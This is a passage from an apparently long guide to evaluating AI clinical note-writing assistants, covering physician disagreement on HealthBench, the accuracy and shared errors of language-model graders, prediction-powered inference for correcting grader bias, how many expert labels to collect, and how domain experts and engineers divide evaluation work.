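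The readers also disagreed about the students' strengths. The reliability of their average scores was 0.82 for the whole essay, but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. On phrasing, one reader rated every model above the students, and another rated the students above every model. The rubric gave full marks for spelling if fewer than 1% of words were misspelled, a rule that anyone can apply. The readers had included creative content without agreeing on how to recognise it, and the rubric offered only "yes" for 10 points or "no" for none.

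The study doesn't report an overall judgement separate from the rubric, so it doesn't show which essays the readers would have preferred without it. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning the sources of an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. The study included only six student essays, so its result is best treated as a reason to inspect each criterion separately. A total score can be reliable even when experts hardly agree on some of the criteria.

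### Where physicians disagree

Experts disagree in medicine too, even when they apply the same written criterion to the same answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* examines the physicians' gold labels on the benchmark's 34 consensus criteria. In each case, physicians judged whether one response met one criterion, and nearly all of the 29,511 cases had exactly two physicians. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", two physicians who chose "met" at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

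The analysis attributes 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion. The remaining 81.8% lies at the level of the individual case. Differences in how strict the physicians are therefore explain very little of the variation. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes differences in quality as well as disagreement, because some responses clearly meet a criterion and others clearly don't. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which two physicians disagree. That is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, so disagreement over the same case makes up roughly three-fifths of all the variation. In the analysis of disagreement alone, the choice of criterion explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of it, and the rest remains at case level.

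Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. This pattern is partly circular because the measure of quality is based on the physicians' own verdicts, so a response that splits two physicians looks borderline for that reason alone. Quality is still related to disagreement in a version of the analysis that reduces this circularity, but it explains only 3% of the disagreement.

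Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had marked whether each conversation left out important context or was ambiguously worded, and whether it raised a question that medicine has not settled.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

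Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55. Medical ambiguity had no measurable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval: 0.82 to 1.25). Two physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can still agree that a good response should say so. But if they don't know the patient's age or what drugs she takes, each may imagine a different patient.

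### What better prompts and criteria could repair

Adding missing information to prompts could reduce disagreement by almost a third, even though these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Across the three groups, physicians disagreed on 19.2% of cases. If adding the missing information lowered the third group's rate to 13.2%, the overall rate would fall to 13.3%. The categories explain so little of the variation because physicians still agreed on most cases with missing information and disagreed on many complete ones.

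This calculation assumes that missing information caused the extra disagreement, which the study can't prove. Conversations with missing information may also involve criteria that are harder to judge. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of criteria on whether a response sought the context it needed.

Completing every prompt would also make the test less realistic. Patients often leave out important facts, and a good assistant has to ask for them. For those conversations, the test writers could leave the facts out and tell the graders how to handle the omission. For example, a criterion could say that a response passes only if it asks about current medications before recommending a drug.

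Rewording the criteria might help a little. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more evaluative language, such as "appropriate", but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. The study covers only HealthBench's shared criteria, so it doesn't measure how often physicians would disagree on task-specific ones, which leave less to interpret.

Rewording cannot remove the disagreement that comes from a physician's own inconsistency. No physician in the study judged the same case twice, so the amount of this disagreement is unknown. The paper cites research in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

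The physician can measure her own consistency by judging 50 notes again a few weeks later without seeing her first verdicts, which would take her five hours. A colleague judges the same notes for comparison. If she contradicts herself almost as often as her colleague contradicts her, most of their disagreement is noise, and little is lost by leaving it out of the rubric. If she is consistent but her colleague still disagrees, they have different standards, and the hospital has to choose one standard before anyone can write a criterion.

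## How much expert time must go into checking

Even after the hospital has a written standard and an automated grader to apply it, the team needs gold labels from the physician to check the grader. The number of labels depends on how good the grader is and how precise the result must be.

### How well graders apply expert criteria

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on long research reports. Three commercial AI research assistants each answered 101 questions, and each question had 20 to 43 criteria. Nine annotators judged the 303 reports against the criteria, as did GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Building the test took over 2,800 hours of human work, about 28 hours a question. The paper calls the rubric writers experts, meaning that they had strong science or engineering backgrounds and were skilled at designing tests. They chose subjects they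 knew, but they weren't specialists in each one.

The team measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Plain accuracy can make a poor grader look good. If 77% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" is right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44.

On yes-or-no verdicts, the three graders scored between 0.72 and 0.76. When they could also answer "partially satisfied", they scored between 0.53 and 0.57. This drop of about 20 points is weaker evidence against partial credit than it seems, because the team produced the yes-or-no verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removed every disagreement between those two answers. A grader is also less likely to match a person by luck when there are three answers. Still, partial credit added little here, because the three assistants ranked in the same order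 with or without it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports plain accuracy for five newer graders. They matched teaching assistants on 76% to 81% of yes-or-no criteria for students' chemistry answers, and physicians on 70% to 80% of criteria from HealthBench. Physicians chose "met" in 77% of HealthBench's consensus verdicts, so a grader that always said "met" would probably have been right about as often as the five were on that benchmark. However, it would have caught no failures, while the five graders caught some.

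*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) found that dietitians agreed with a language model 68% of the time about which of two answers was better overall, and clinical psychologists agreed with it 64% of the time. These rates are close to the 66% that OpenAI's grader later reached on GDPval.

### Does the verdict depend on the answer?

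Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a grader's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without seeing the answers. It beat chance on both HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, scoring above 0.5 and in some cases above 0.8 after the researchers adjusted for one verdict being more common than the other.

This isn't necessarily a fault in the grader, because anyone could guess many verdicts from the criteria alone. Most notes will record the patient's main complaint, for example, and few will mention a rare drug interaction. The researchers' next two experiments are more worrying. They had a small language model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and the other to violate it. The grader gave the two answers different verdicts in only 37.7% of the pairs. The researchers then kept the answers fixed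 and reversed the meaning of the criteria, and the grader changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model much weaker than the graders in ResearchRubrics, and some of the machine-written answers may not have done what the researchers intended. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current graders. But the experiment is easy to repeat and takes almost none of the physician's time. An engineer can change "stopped lisinopril" to "takes lisinopril" in draft B and see whether the verdict on the first criterion changes to "no".

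Newer models can also misapply a criterion because of how it is worded. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check for *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that a response failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then returned the verdict "met". GPT-6 Luna made the same error without giving a reason. It would probably be safer to ask the model whether the response contains a follow-up question and have the scoring formula deduct points if it does.

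In ResearchRubrics, including short examples in the criteria raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.04, but having a language model expand the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples lowered it by about 0.2. The drop seems to come from what the model adds, because in *Agreement Without Alignment*, a rewrite that was not allowed to add requirements changed agreement with people by less than 0.01.

### Why other graders can't replace the physician

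A team that is short of labels might run several graders and trust them where they agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested a version of this with five graders. The researchers found the criteria the graders disagreed on most, without using human labels, and had a language model rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval: −0.037 to 0.021).

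The rewriting produced no clear gain of either kind on HealthBench or on a set of chatbot conversations. The editing model could detect that a criterion had two readings, but it had no information about which one the experts meant. The paper suggests using the graders' disagreements to find ambiguous criteria and a few human labels to decide what those criteria should mean. Providing those labels would be a good use of an hour of the physician's time.

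Graders can also agree because they share a blind spot. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five language models with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between pairs of judges:

| What they judged | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
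| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level. On checkable requirements, it reached 88%. This supports writing criteria that a grader can check against the transcript. The low figure for invented content is a concern for a hospital, since the penicillin allergy in draft C was invented.

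One of the graders Rao and Callison-Burch studied, Jev, is a cheap model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. On the verdicts where Jev was most confidently wrong, three larger language models made the same error 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies made many of the same mistakes. Letting the larger models decide whenever Jev was unsure raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

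The physician can't spend all her time on notes the graders disagree about, because many of the errors are in notes they all agree on. She also has to label some notes that the team picks at random.

### Correcting the grader's average

Suppose she labels 200 random notes from one version of the assistant, which takes her 20 hours, and the grader judges the same notes:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
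|---|---|---|---|
| Physician accepts | 158 | 2 | 160 |
| Physician rejects | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

She and the grader agree on 182 of the 200 notes, or 91%, but the grader passed 16 of the 40 notes she rejected, or 40%. With only 40 rejected notes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%.

The grader also judges 5,000 notes that the physician hasn't seen, and passes 88% of them. The statistical margin of error on that figure is under one percentage point, but the figure is about seven points too high, judging by the labelled notes, where the grader passed 87% and the physician accepted 80%. Subtracting the seven points gives a corrected estimate of 81%.

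Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this correction, which survey statisticians had long used in similar forms, into a general method:

corrected average = grader's average on the unlabelled notes − average of (grade − label) on the labelled notes

95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of (grade − label) / n + variance of the grades / N)

Here n is the number of labelled notes and N the number of unlabelled ones. In the example, the two variances are about 0.085 and 0.106, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.085/200 + 0.106/5,000), or 4.1 points. The labels alone would give an estimate of 80% with a margin of 5.5 points. The method makes no assumptions about how the grader works, but the labelled notes must be a random sample of the notes the team wants to know about. If the physician labels only notes that look suspicious, the correction will be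 wrong.

A poor grader can make this estimate worse than the labels alone, because its random errors add noise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled notes − grader's average on labelled notes)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and with λ = 0 the team ignores the grader. The method chooses λ from the data. Here λ is about 0.8, which gives 80% + 0.8 × (88% − 87%) = 80.8%, with a margin of 4.0 points.

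In practice the benefit varies. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning on four collections of short texts. On average, both methods came closer to the results from a full set of expert labels than a small number of expert labels did alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its results varied more between collections. Both methods treat the expert labels as the truth, so neither corrects errors in them.

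### What a label is worth

The grader's value depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the physician's. With the best weight and unlimited machine grades, n labels are as informative as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a grader. This follows from the share of the variation in her labels that the grader predicts, which is ρ². The machine grades settle that share, and her labels have to settle the rest.

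| Correlation ρ | 200 labels do the work of |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.8 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

In the example, ρ is almost exactly 0.7, so the physician's 20 hours are equivalent to about 39 with unlimited machine grades and about 38 with 5,000. Grading another 50,000 notes by machine would therefore add almost nothing, while raising ρ to 0.9 would help as much as hundreds of extra labels.

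Agreement is a poor guide to this value. If the physician accepts 95% of notes, a grader that passes everything agrees with her 95% of the time but catches none of the bad notes. A team should report the two-by-two table of the grader's verdicts against the physician's, so that readers can calculate the correlation and both kinds of error.

### When a grader saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a grader no better than the model it grades can at most double the value of each label. Their theorem holds under these conditions:

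- The expert's verdicts and the grader's verdicts are both yes or no.
- The team draws the labelled outputs independently and at random from the same source as the rest.
- The method for combining labels and grades is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average, and it uses only the verdicts and not the content of the outputs.
- The grader agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs truly pass.

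Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so n labels are worth at most 2n, however many outputs the machine grades. The paper proves a similar limit for graders that return probabilities, though only for prediction-powered inference.

The last condition compares how often the grader agrees with the physician to the share of notes that are acceptable, which is how often a grader that passed every note would agree with her. The theorem covers any grader that agrees with her no more often than this, and such a grader makes at least as many errors as there are bad notes. If 10% of notes are bad, the most useful grader the theorem covers would catch all of them and wrongly fail an equal number of good ones. Half of its rejections would then be wrong, ρ² would be 0.44, and each label would count as 1.8.

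In the running example, the grader agrees with the physician 91% of the time and 80% of the assistant's notes are acceptable, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even so, each label counts for slightly less than two. If the assistant improves until 95% of its notes are acceptable, the grader will have to agree with the physician more than 95% of the time to stay outside the theorem's limit.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the gain on two public tests, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no grades, the gain was often well below two, and it exceeded two only when the leading models of the time graded Llama 2-7B, a much weaker model. Those models are now old, but the limit follows from the mathematics, so it also applies to new models and to any other cheap substitute for an expert, including crowd workers.

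The limit rises if the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes half as many, each label could count as up to four. The grader might have this advantage when judging an output is much easier than producing it, and a good rubric is meant to make judging easier. For example, checking whether a note says that the patient stopped lisinopril is simpler than writing the note. But the accuracies of 70% to 80% on HealthBench's criteria suggest that a rubric doesn't guarantee the advantage, so the team has to measure it.

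### Why each new version needs new labels

The seven-point correction applies only to the version the physician labelled. Suppose that 95% of the next version's notes are acceptable, and that the grader still passes about 99% of good notes and 40% of bad ones. It will pass about 96% of the new notes, which is only about one point too high because there are fewer bad notes to pass by mistake. If the team subtracted seven points again, it would report 89% and might greatly underestimate the improvement.

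When the two error rates stay the same, the team can use them instead:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − share of bad notes passed) / (share of good notes passed − share of bad notes passed)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the grader's error rates into the estimate, and lets the team set bounds on them when it doesn't know them exactly. If the team knows only that the grader passes between 30% and 50% of bad notes, an observed rate of 88% means that between 78% and 84% of the notes are acceptable, before any sampling error. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure. But the error rates can move outside the bounds. If a new version starts inventing allergies in its notes, a grader that reliably caught wrong medications may miss most of its errors.

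The danger is greatest when a team uses a grader to choose between versions. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 91% agreement can overstate one version's pass rate by up to nine points and understate another's by the same amount. In the worst case, a version with a true pass rate of 70% would score 79%, and one with a true rate of 86% would score 77%. Real graders seldom err this unevenly, but only labels on both versions can rule it out.

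### How many labels to collect

The team can work backwards from the precision it needs. If b is the share of acceptable notes and E is the margin of error, the number of labels is

n = 1.96² × b × (1 − b) × (1 − ρ²) / E²

With b = 0.8, six minutes a label and as many machine grades as the team likes, this gives:

| Margin of error | Labels without a grader | Labels with a grader, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
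| 5 points | 246 (25 hours) | 126 (13 hours) |
| 3 points | 683 (68 hours) | 349 (35 hours) |
| 2 points | 1,537 (154 hours) | 784 (78 hours) |

These figures are for one version. If the physician labels separate samples from two versions, each with a margin of five points, the margin on the difference is about seven points, so she would need many more labels to detect a small improvement. The notes should also come from different consultations. Ten notes on the woman with the cough are likely to share the same faults, so the team would learn less from them than from ten notes on ten patients.

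The formula requires a value for ρ, which the team can't estimate until it has collected some labels, so a pilot of 50 notes is a sensible start. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives similar formulas for planning a study that must detect a difference of a given size. It warns that teams who treat machine grades as gold labels will collect too few real ones.

### How many experts should judge each item

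When physicians disagree, a team can ask several of them to judge each test item or spend the same money on more items. The better choice depends on what an item costs to prepare. Suppose a test has k items and m experts judge each one. Let V be the variance in true quality between items and R the variance between experts judging the same item. If the experts' errors are independent, the variance of the average score is

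(V + R/m) / k

If an item costs a minutes to prepare and each rating costs c minutes, the total time is k × (a + m × c). For a fixed amount of time, k is therefore proportional to 1 / (a + m × c), and the team should choose m to minimise

(V + R/m) × (a + m × c) = V × a + R × c + V × c × m + R × a / m

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √((R / V) × (a / c))

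If the two variances are equal, an item takes 18 minutes to prepare and a rating takes two, then m = √9 = 3. With 100 hours in total, the team's options would be:

| Experts per item | Items | Variance of the average, compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 273 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 250 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 214 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 158 | 1.31 |

Using two to five experts works about equally well, so the team doesn't need exact variances. The team needs more experts when they disagree more. In HealthBench's consensus labels, disagreement over the same case makes up about three-fifths of the variation, so R is roughly 1.5 times V and the formula gives 3.7 experts at these costs.

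If the assistant has already produced thousands of notes and the physician only has to label a sample, a is close to zero, and the team should instead collect one label per note and cover as many notes as possible. A second opinion is then useful mainly for measuring disagreement, and a subset of notes is enough for that. When a team compares two versions on the same consultations, differences in difficulty between consultations partly cancel out, which makes V smaller and justifies more experts per item.

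The formula is for estimating an average. A team can't use it to decide how many physicians should agree before treating one verdict as settled, for example when using a note to teach the grader what a dangerous error looks like. It also doesn't help with a bias the experts share.

Disagreement among physicians also limits how much any grader can help. If three-fifths of the variation in one physician's labels comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case, even a grader that perfectly predicted the average physician's view would have a ρ² of 0.4. With that grader, each of the physician's labels would count for at most 1.7 labels used without one.

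### Checking the test itself

Someone also has to check the test items themselves, because gold labels won't necessarily reveal faults in them. If a rubric requires the wrong dose of a drug, a physician who checks only whether the note meets the criteria will agree with a grader that applies the rubric perfectly.

Errors are common even in tests of mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to verify than in medicine. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In July 2026 OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of work on real software projects, to be broken.

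Broken items can lower scores and hide progress. Suppose 30% of items fail every answer, including correct ones. A model that gets 80% of the sound items right will score 56%, and one that gets 90% right will score 63%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, and no model can score above 70%. If the broken items instead pass bad answers, scores will be too high.

The physician can audit a random sample of items before the team grades anything. For each one, she reads the transcript and decides what a good note must contain before looking at the rubric. If she checks 30 items and finds no faults, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of its items are faulty, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. At ten minutes an item, the audit takes five hours. She should also look at items that every strong model fails, since a broken rubric is a likely explanation. The team has to count those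 separately from the random sample, or it will overestimate how many of its items are faulty.

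## How domain experts and engineers divide the work

The physician can't build the test alone. Someone has to export consultations from the hospital's system, write the automated grader's instructions, run it on thousands of notes and trace faults to their causes in the software. The table below splits the work into eight tasks. Published accounts cover engineers doing the experts' tasks much more than experts doing the engineers' tasks, so the entries on what experts get wrong are partly inference.

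| Task | Who usually does it | What tends to go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Both | Engineers invent cases that lack the quirks of real ones; experts can't tell from memory how common each kind is |
| Reading failures | Expert, with engineers at the start | Engineers pass errors that look harmless to a layperson |
| Naming kinds of error | Expert, often with a model's suggestions | The model lumps together faults with different causes |
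| Writing criteria | Expert | Engineers write criteria that would suit any product |
| Wording criteria for the grader | Engineer, with the expert's approval | Experts can't predict how the grader will read a phrase |
| Running the grader | Engineer | Experts may mistake a change in the grader for a change in the notes |
| Checking the grader | Expert labels, engineer compares | The grader learns the engineers' standard |
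| Revising the test | Both | Engineers drop criteria that outputs rarely fail, including important ones |

AI developers advise companies to put both groups on one team. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends that domain experts and technical leads share ownership of an evaluation, because technical staff shouldn't have to judge on their own what best serves customers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 test tasks drawn from real failures, which engineers can find in the bug tracker and support queue. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives the example of a transcript-summarising tool whose team combines data from real use with examples created by professional writers.

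In *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommend that a domain expert read at least 30 outputs and write free-form comments on whatever looks wrong. She should do this before seeing any model's suggestions, which could bias her. A model can then look for similar failures and propose categories, but the expert has to check both. In one of their examples, a model puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem.

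Engineers are useful in this first reading too. If draft B leaves out the patient's smoking history, the physician notices the omission, and an engineer may notice that the software cut off the last minute of the transcript. Husain writes that he often finds obvious faults in fields he doesn't know, such as a chatbot that gets confused when people send several short text messages in a row. These recommendations come from consulting and teaching rather than experiments, and Husain calls them "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

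### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team divided the work. From June to August 2025, Szymanski worked at a private US university on the team building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The team had three developers. A teaching scholar set the project's goals, and consultants from the university's teaching centre were the domain experts. Szymanski recorded 70.8 hours of observations, read the team's messages and interviewed the developers, the scholar and several of the experts.

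The study identifies four practices: finding workarounds to collect expert conversations, adding synthetic data, writing criteria with experts, and combining expert, developer and machine grading. All four arose from a shortage of expert time or data.

The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but they learned that recording could discourage lecturers from speaking openly. They staged conversations instead, but with only four participants, and the transcripts needed too much cleaning. They then built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer with a teaching problem and the expert typed the replies. Eighteen experts produced more than 130 dialogues this way, working for hourly pay whenever it suited them. The work was still tiring, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time because the simulated problems kept repeating. That expert suggested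 speaking instead of typing.

The dialogues were useful for testing but too few to train on, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic ones that imitated them. They had no time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and judged only the outputs of the model trained on them.

The developers first drafted the criteria from advice they found online. They could see the draft was generic, and one of them guessed that expert help would raise its quality from six out of ten to nine. They held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each, about nine hours of expert time in total. The experts made the criteria more descriptive. They also saw where the automated grader's scores differed from their own judgement, but they couldn't change a criterion and see how the score changed, so most of their edits were small.

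Several experts also kept slipping back into evaluating the chatbot instead of the criteria a grader would use to evaluate it. They wanted to see the criteria beforehand and to test changes live. An engineer could provide both with about a day of preparation, which would make much better use of the experts' nine scarce hours.

Expert time ran short again when the team needed labels to check the grader. For each label, an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The experts found this so tedious that the developers took over the labeling. The developers believed the workshops had taught them how experts would apply the criteria. They adjusted the grader until its rankings came closer to the manual assessments, including their own.

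The developers may have been right, but working alongside experts is weak evidence that someone can judge like one. They could have checked by comparing their ratings of 30 conversations with an expert's. Without that check, a grader that agrees with the developers may only be repeating their mistakes. In the clinical example, an engineer who sees nothing wrong with listing lisinopril as a current medication would teach the grader to accept draft A.

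The developers also decided which criteria to keep. If most outputs got perfect scores on a criterion, the technical lead thought it might not be important, and the team tried another that separated the chatbot from a standard GPT model. This is reasonable for comparing two models but dangerous when building a safety test. For example, 99% of notes might pass a criterion against invented allergies, but the test still needs it to catch the other 1%. The physician should be able to veto the removal of any criterion.

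Money doesn't fully explain why the experts took part. They were curious about AI and trusted colleagues at their own university, and they said they would have felt less comfortable helping a commercial project. Even so, one expert worried about giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks". A company that hires strangers through a platform can't count on the same goodwill. Because the study followed only one team, it can't show how often developers elsewhere take over the experts' tasks.

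### What experts, lay users and models write down

An earlier study, *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), compared the criteria written by experts, lay users and GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The experts were five registered dietitians and five licensed mathematics teachers, and the lay users had consulted a dietitian or had help from a tutor. Each person worked on three prompts in one field. They wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then saw three answers from different language models and could add to or change their list. GPT-4o went through the same two steps.

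In one prompt, a person who wants to manage their blood sugar asks about a breakfast cereal. The groups' criteria for alternatives show the general pattern:

| Group | Criterion on alternatives | What the group tended to add | What it tended to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | Less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Exact thresholds, named diets to avoid, follow-up questions | Layout, until they saw answers |
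| Lay users | The foods should be high in fibre | Clear headings, prices, plain language, reasons for the advice | Precise professional standards |
| GPT-4o | The answer includes possible substitutes | Checks that the answer follows the prompt | Specific content |

The pattern was similar in mathematics. Teachers wanted the answer to explain why a method works, while lay users asked for diagrams and help with their mistakes. Only GPT-4o's criteria required language suited to the student's school year. The prompt had included the year, but the teachers overlooked it.

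The groups differed much more in the content of their criteria than in the number. The paper reports that experts wrote more criteria than lay users in both fields, but its counts support this only for nutrition. Across the three prompts, the teachers wrote an average total of 14 criteria before seeing answers and 19 afterwards, compared with 15 and 20 for the lay users.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend consulting experts before anyone has seen an output, when they draw on professional knowledge rather than react to a particular text. Developers can put lay users' preferences for clear presentation into the system's instructions or collect them in later usability tests. Models can check simple requirements, such as whether the answer does what the prompt asked. This would save experts time because they wouldn't have to review batches of outputs.

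People who see outputs before writing criteria may end up rewarding whatever the current version happens to do. For example, when one answer advised drinking plenty of water, some lay users and GPT-4o added a criterion requiring that advice. But some of the criteria that experts added after seeing outputs were substantive. One dietitian added allergens after seeing an answer that left them out, and teachers added criteria on giving hints, probably because the models kept giving away the full solution. An expert who left after the first stage would have missed these problems.

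Husain and Shankar give the opposite advice in *AI Evals*. They prefer that the expert read some outputs before writing a detailed rubric, because reviewers with a checklist may overlook anything that isn't on it. The 2024 study can't settle the disagreement, since it compared how detailed the criteria were and didn't test whether they picked out better answers. The physician can get most of the benefit of both approaches by taking five minutes to write a short list before she opens the drafts, then adding to it as she reads. She should mark the later additions so she can check whether she would have wanted each one if she hadn't read the drafts.

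GPT-4o is now old, but newer models also missed many human-written criteria in RubricBench. The chatbot developers' first draft had the same weakness as GPT-4o's criteria, because it described good advice in general terms.

### From an expert's standard to a grader's instructions

A good criterion can still fail if the grader interprets it differently than its author intended. Suppose a physician writes that a note needs "appropriate safety-netting", a medical term for telling patients which symptoms mean they should come back. An engineer who doesn't know the term will ask what it means, and the physician's answer is probably a better criterion than the original.

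Even people who evaluate models for a living find it hard to word grading criteria. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) asked eight data scientists and engineers to write criteria for choosing the best headline for a news story. The participants wanted to revise their criteria several times. One said it was hard to work out what makes a title good and to express the criteria in a way that made sense to the model. An engineer can help the physician with the wording, but only the physician can decide what makes a clinical note good.

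Engineers faced a harder version of this problem when they built expert systems, programs that gave professional advice by applying if-then rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who championed expert systems, described getting knowledge out of experts and into programs as the bottleneck. The engineer had to learn enough medicine to ask useful questions, and the expert had to explain decisions she normally made without thinking. Each new rule could also interact with the old ones, so a system needed more testing as it grew.

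Rubrics avoid part of this bottleneck. A criterion only has to detect one feature of a finished note, whereas MYCIN's rules had to produce a recommendation. The physician can also write the criterion in ordinary language and correct it herself, because the grader is a language model. But she still has to explain her judgement, and the chatbot team ran out of expert time long before it had graded all its outputs.

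An expert can use that time well by thinking aloud as she works. In *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, Husain and Shankar recommend doing this with a handful of outputs, and they report that one hour can reveal a great deal. An engineer who hears the physician say "she's on lisinopril, so I'd want to know about the cough" learns that the drug and the cough may be connected, which he couldn't have learned from a "fail" label alone.

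Written reasons serve the same purpose for a larger sample. *Build an expert judge*, a Google guide from Chrome for Developers, has experts label 30 to 50 outputs as pass or fail and write a reason for each verdict. Where the experts and the grader disagree, engineers compare the experts' reasons with the grader's explanations, then revise the grader's instructions. If the physician needs eight minutes to judge a note and explain her verdict, 50 notes take a little under seven hours. Fifty notes are enough to find many misunderstandings, but too few to measure the grader's accuracy closely.

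Husain and Shankar ask for more labels, 100 to 200 for each kind of failure a grader has to detect. At six minutes a label, that is 10 to 20 hours per kind, so five kinds could use up the physician's 100 hours unless the same notes serve for several of them. Engineers can save her time by first fixing faults that only need a clearer instruction to the assistant. The team also doesn't need her labels for requirements that ordinary code can check, such as whether every note has a date.

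To save more time, Chrome for Developers suggests letting a language model write the first labels and reasons, which the experts then correct. But experts may accept a plausible verdict that they wouldn't have reached themselves. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* notes that grading before seeing a model's verdict protects people from its influence but leaves them without support on difficult judgements. For gold labels, the physician should give her verdict first, because those labels are meant to show where she and the grader differ. She can read the model's reasons afterwards and note whether they changed her mind.

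### One expert with the final say

Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies to let one person decide what counts as a good output. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), they call this person a "benevolent dictator", who might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. The expert listens to colleagues but makes the decisions, so the team doesn't stall over conflicting labels. They add that a company that needs five experts to judge one interaction may be building a product with too broad a scope.

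Large organisations and products that span different fields or cultures can use several experts. Those experts should label the same outputs independently, find the part of the rubric that caused each disagreement and rewrite it. If they still disagree, one expert decides and records the reason.

The main objection to relying on one expert is that the grader will inherit that person's biases, as Chrome for Developers warns. With two experts, a team can see where they disagree, and with three it can take a majority vote. Canvas Medical learned how often its clinicians' rubrics disagreed only because it had two rubrics for each case.

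### When several experts disagree

The usual measure of agreement between two experts on yes-or-no labels is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

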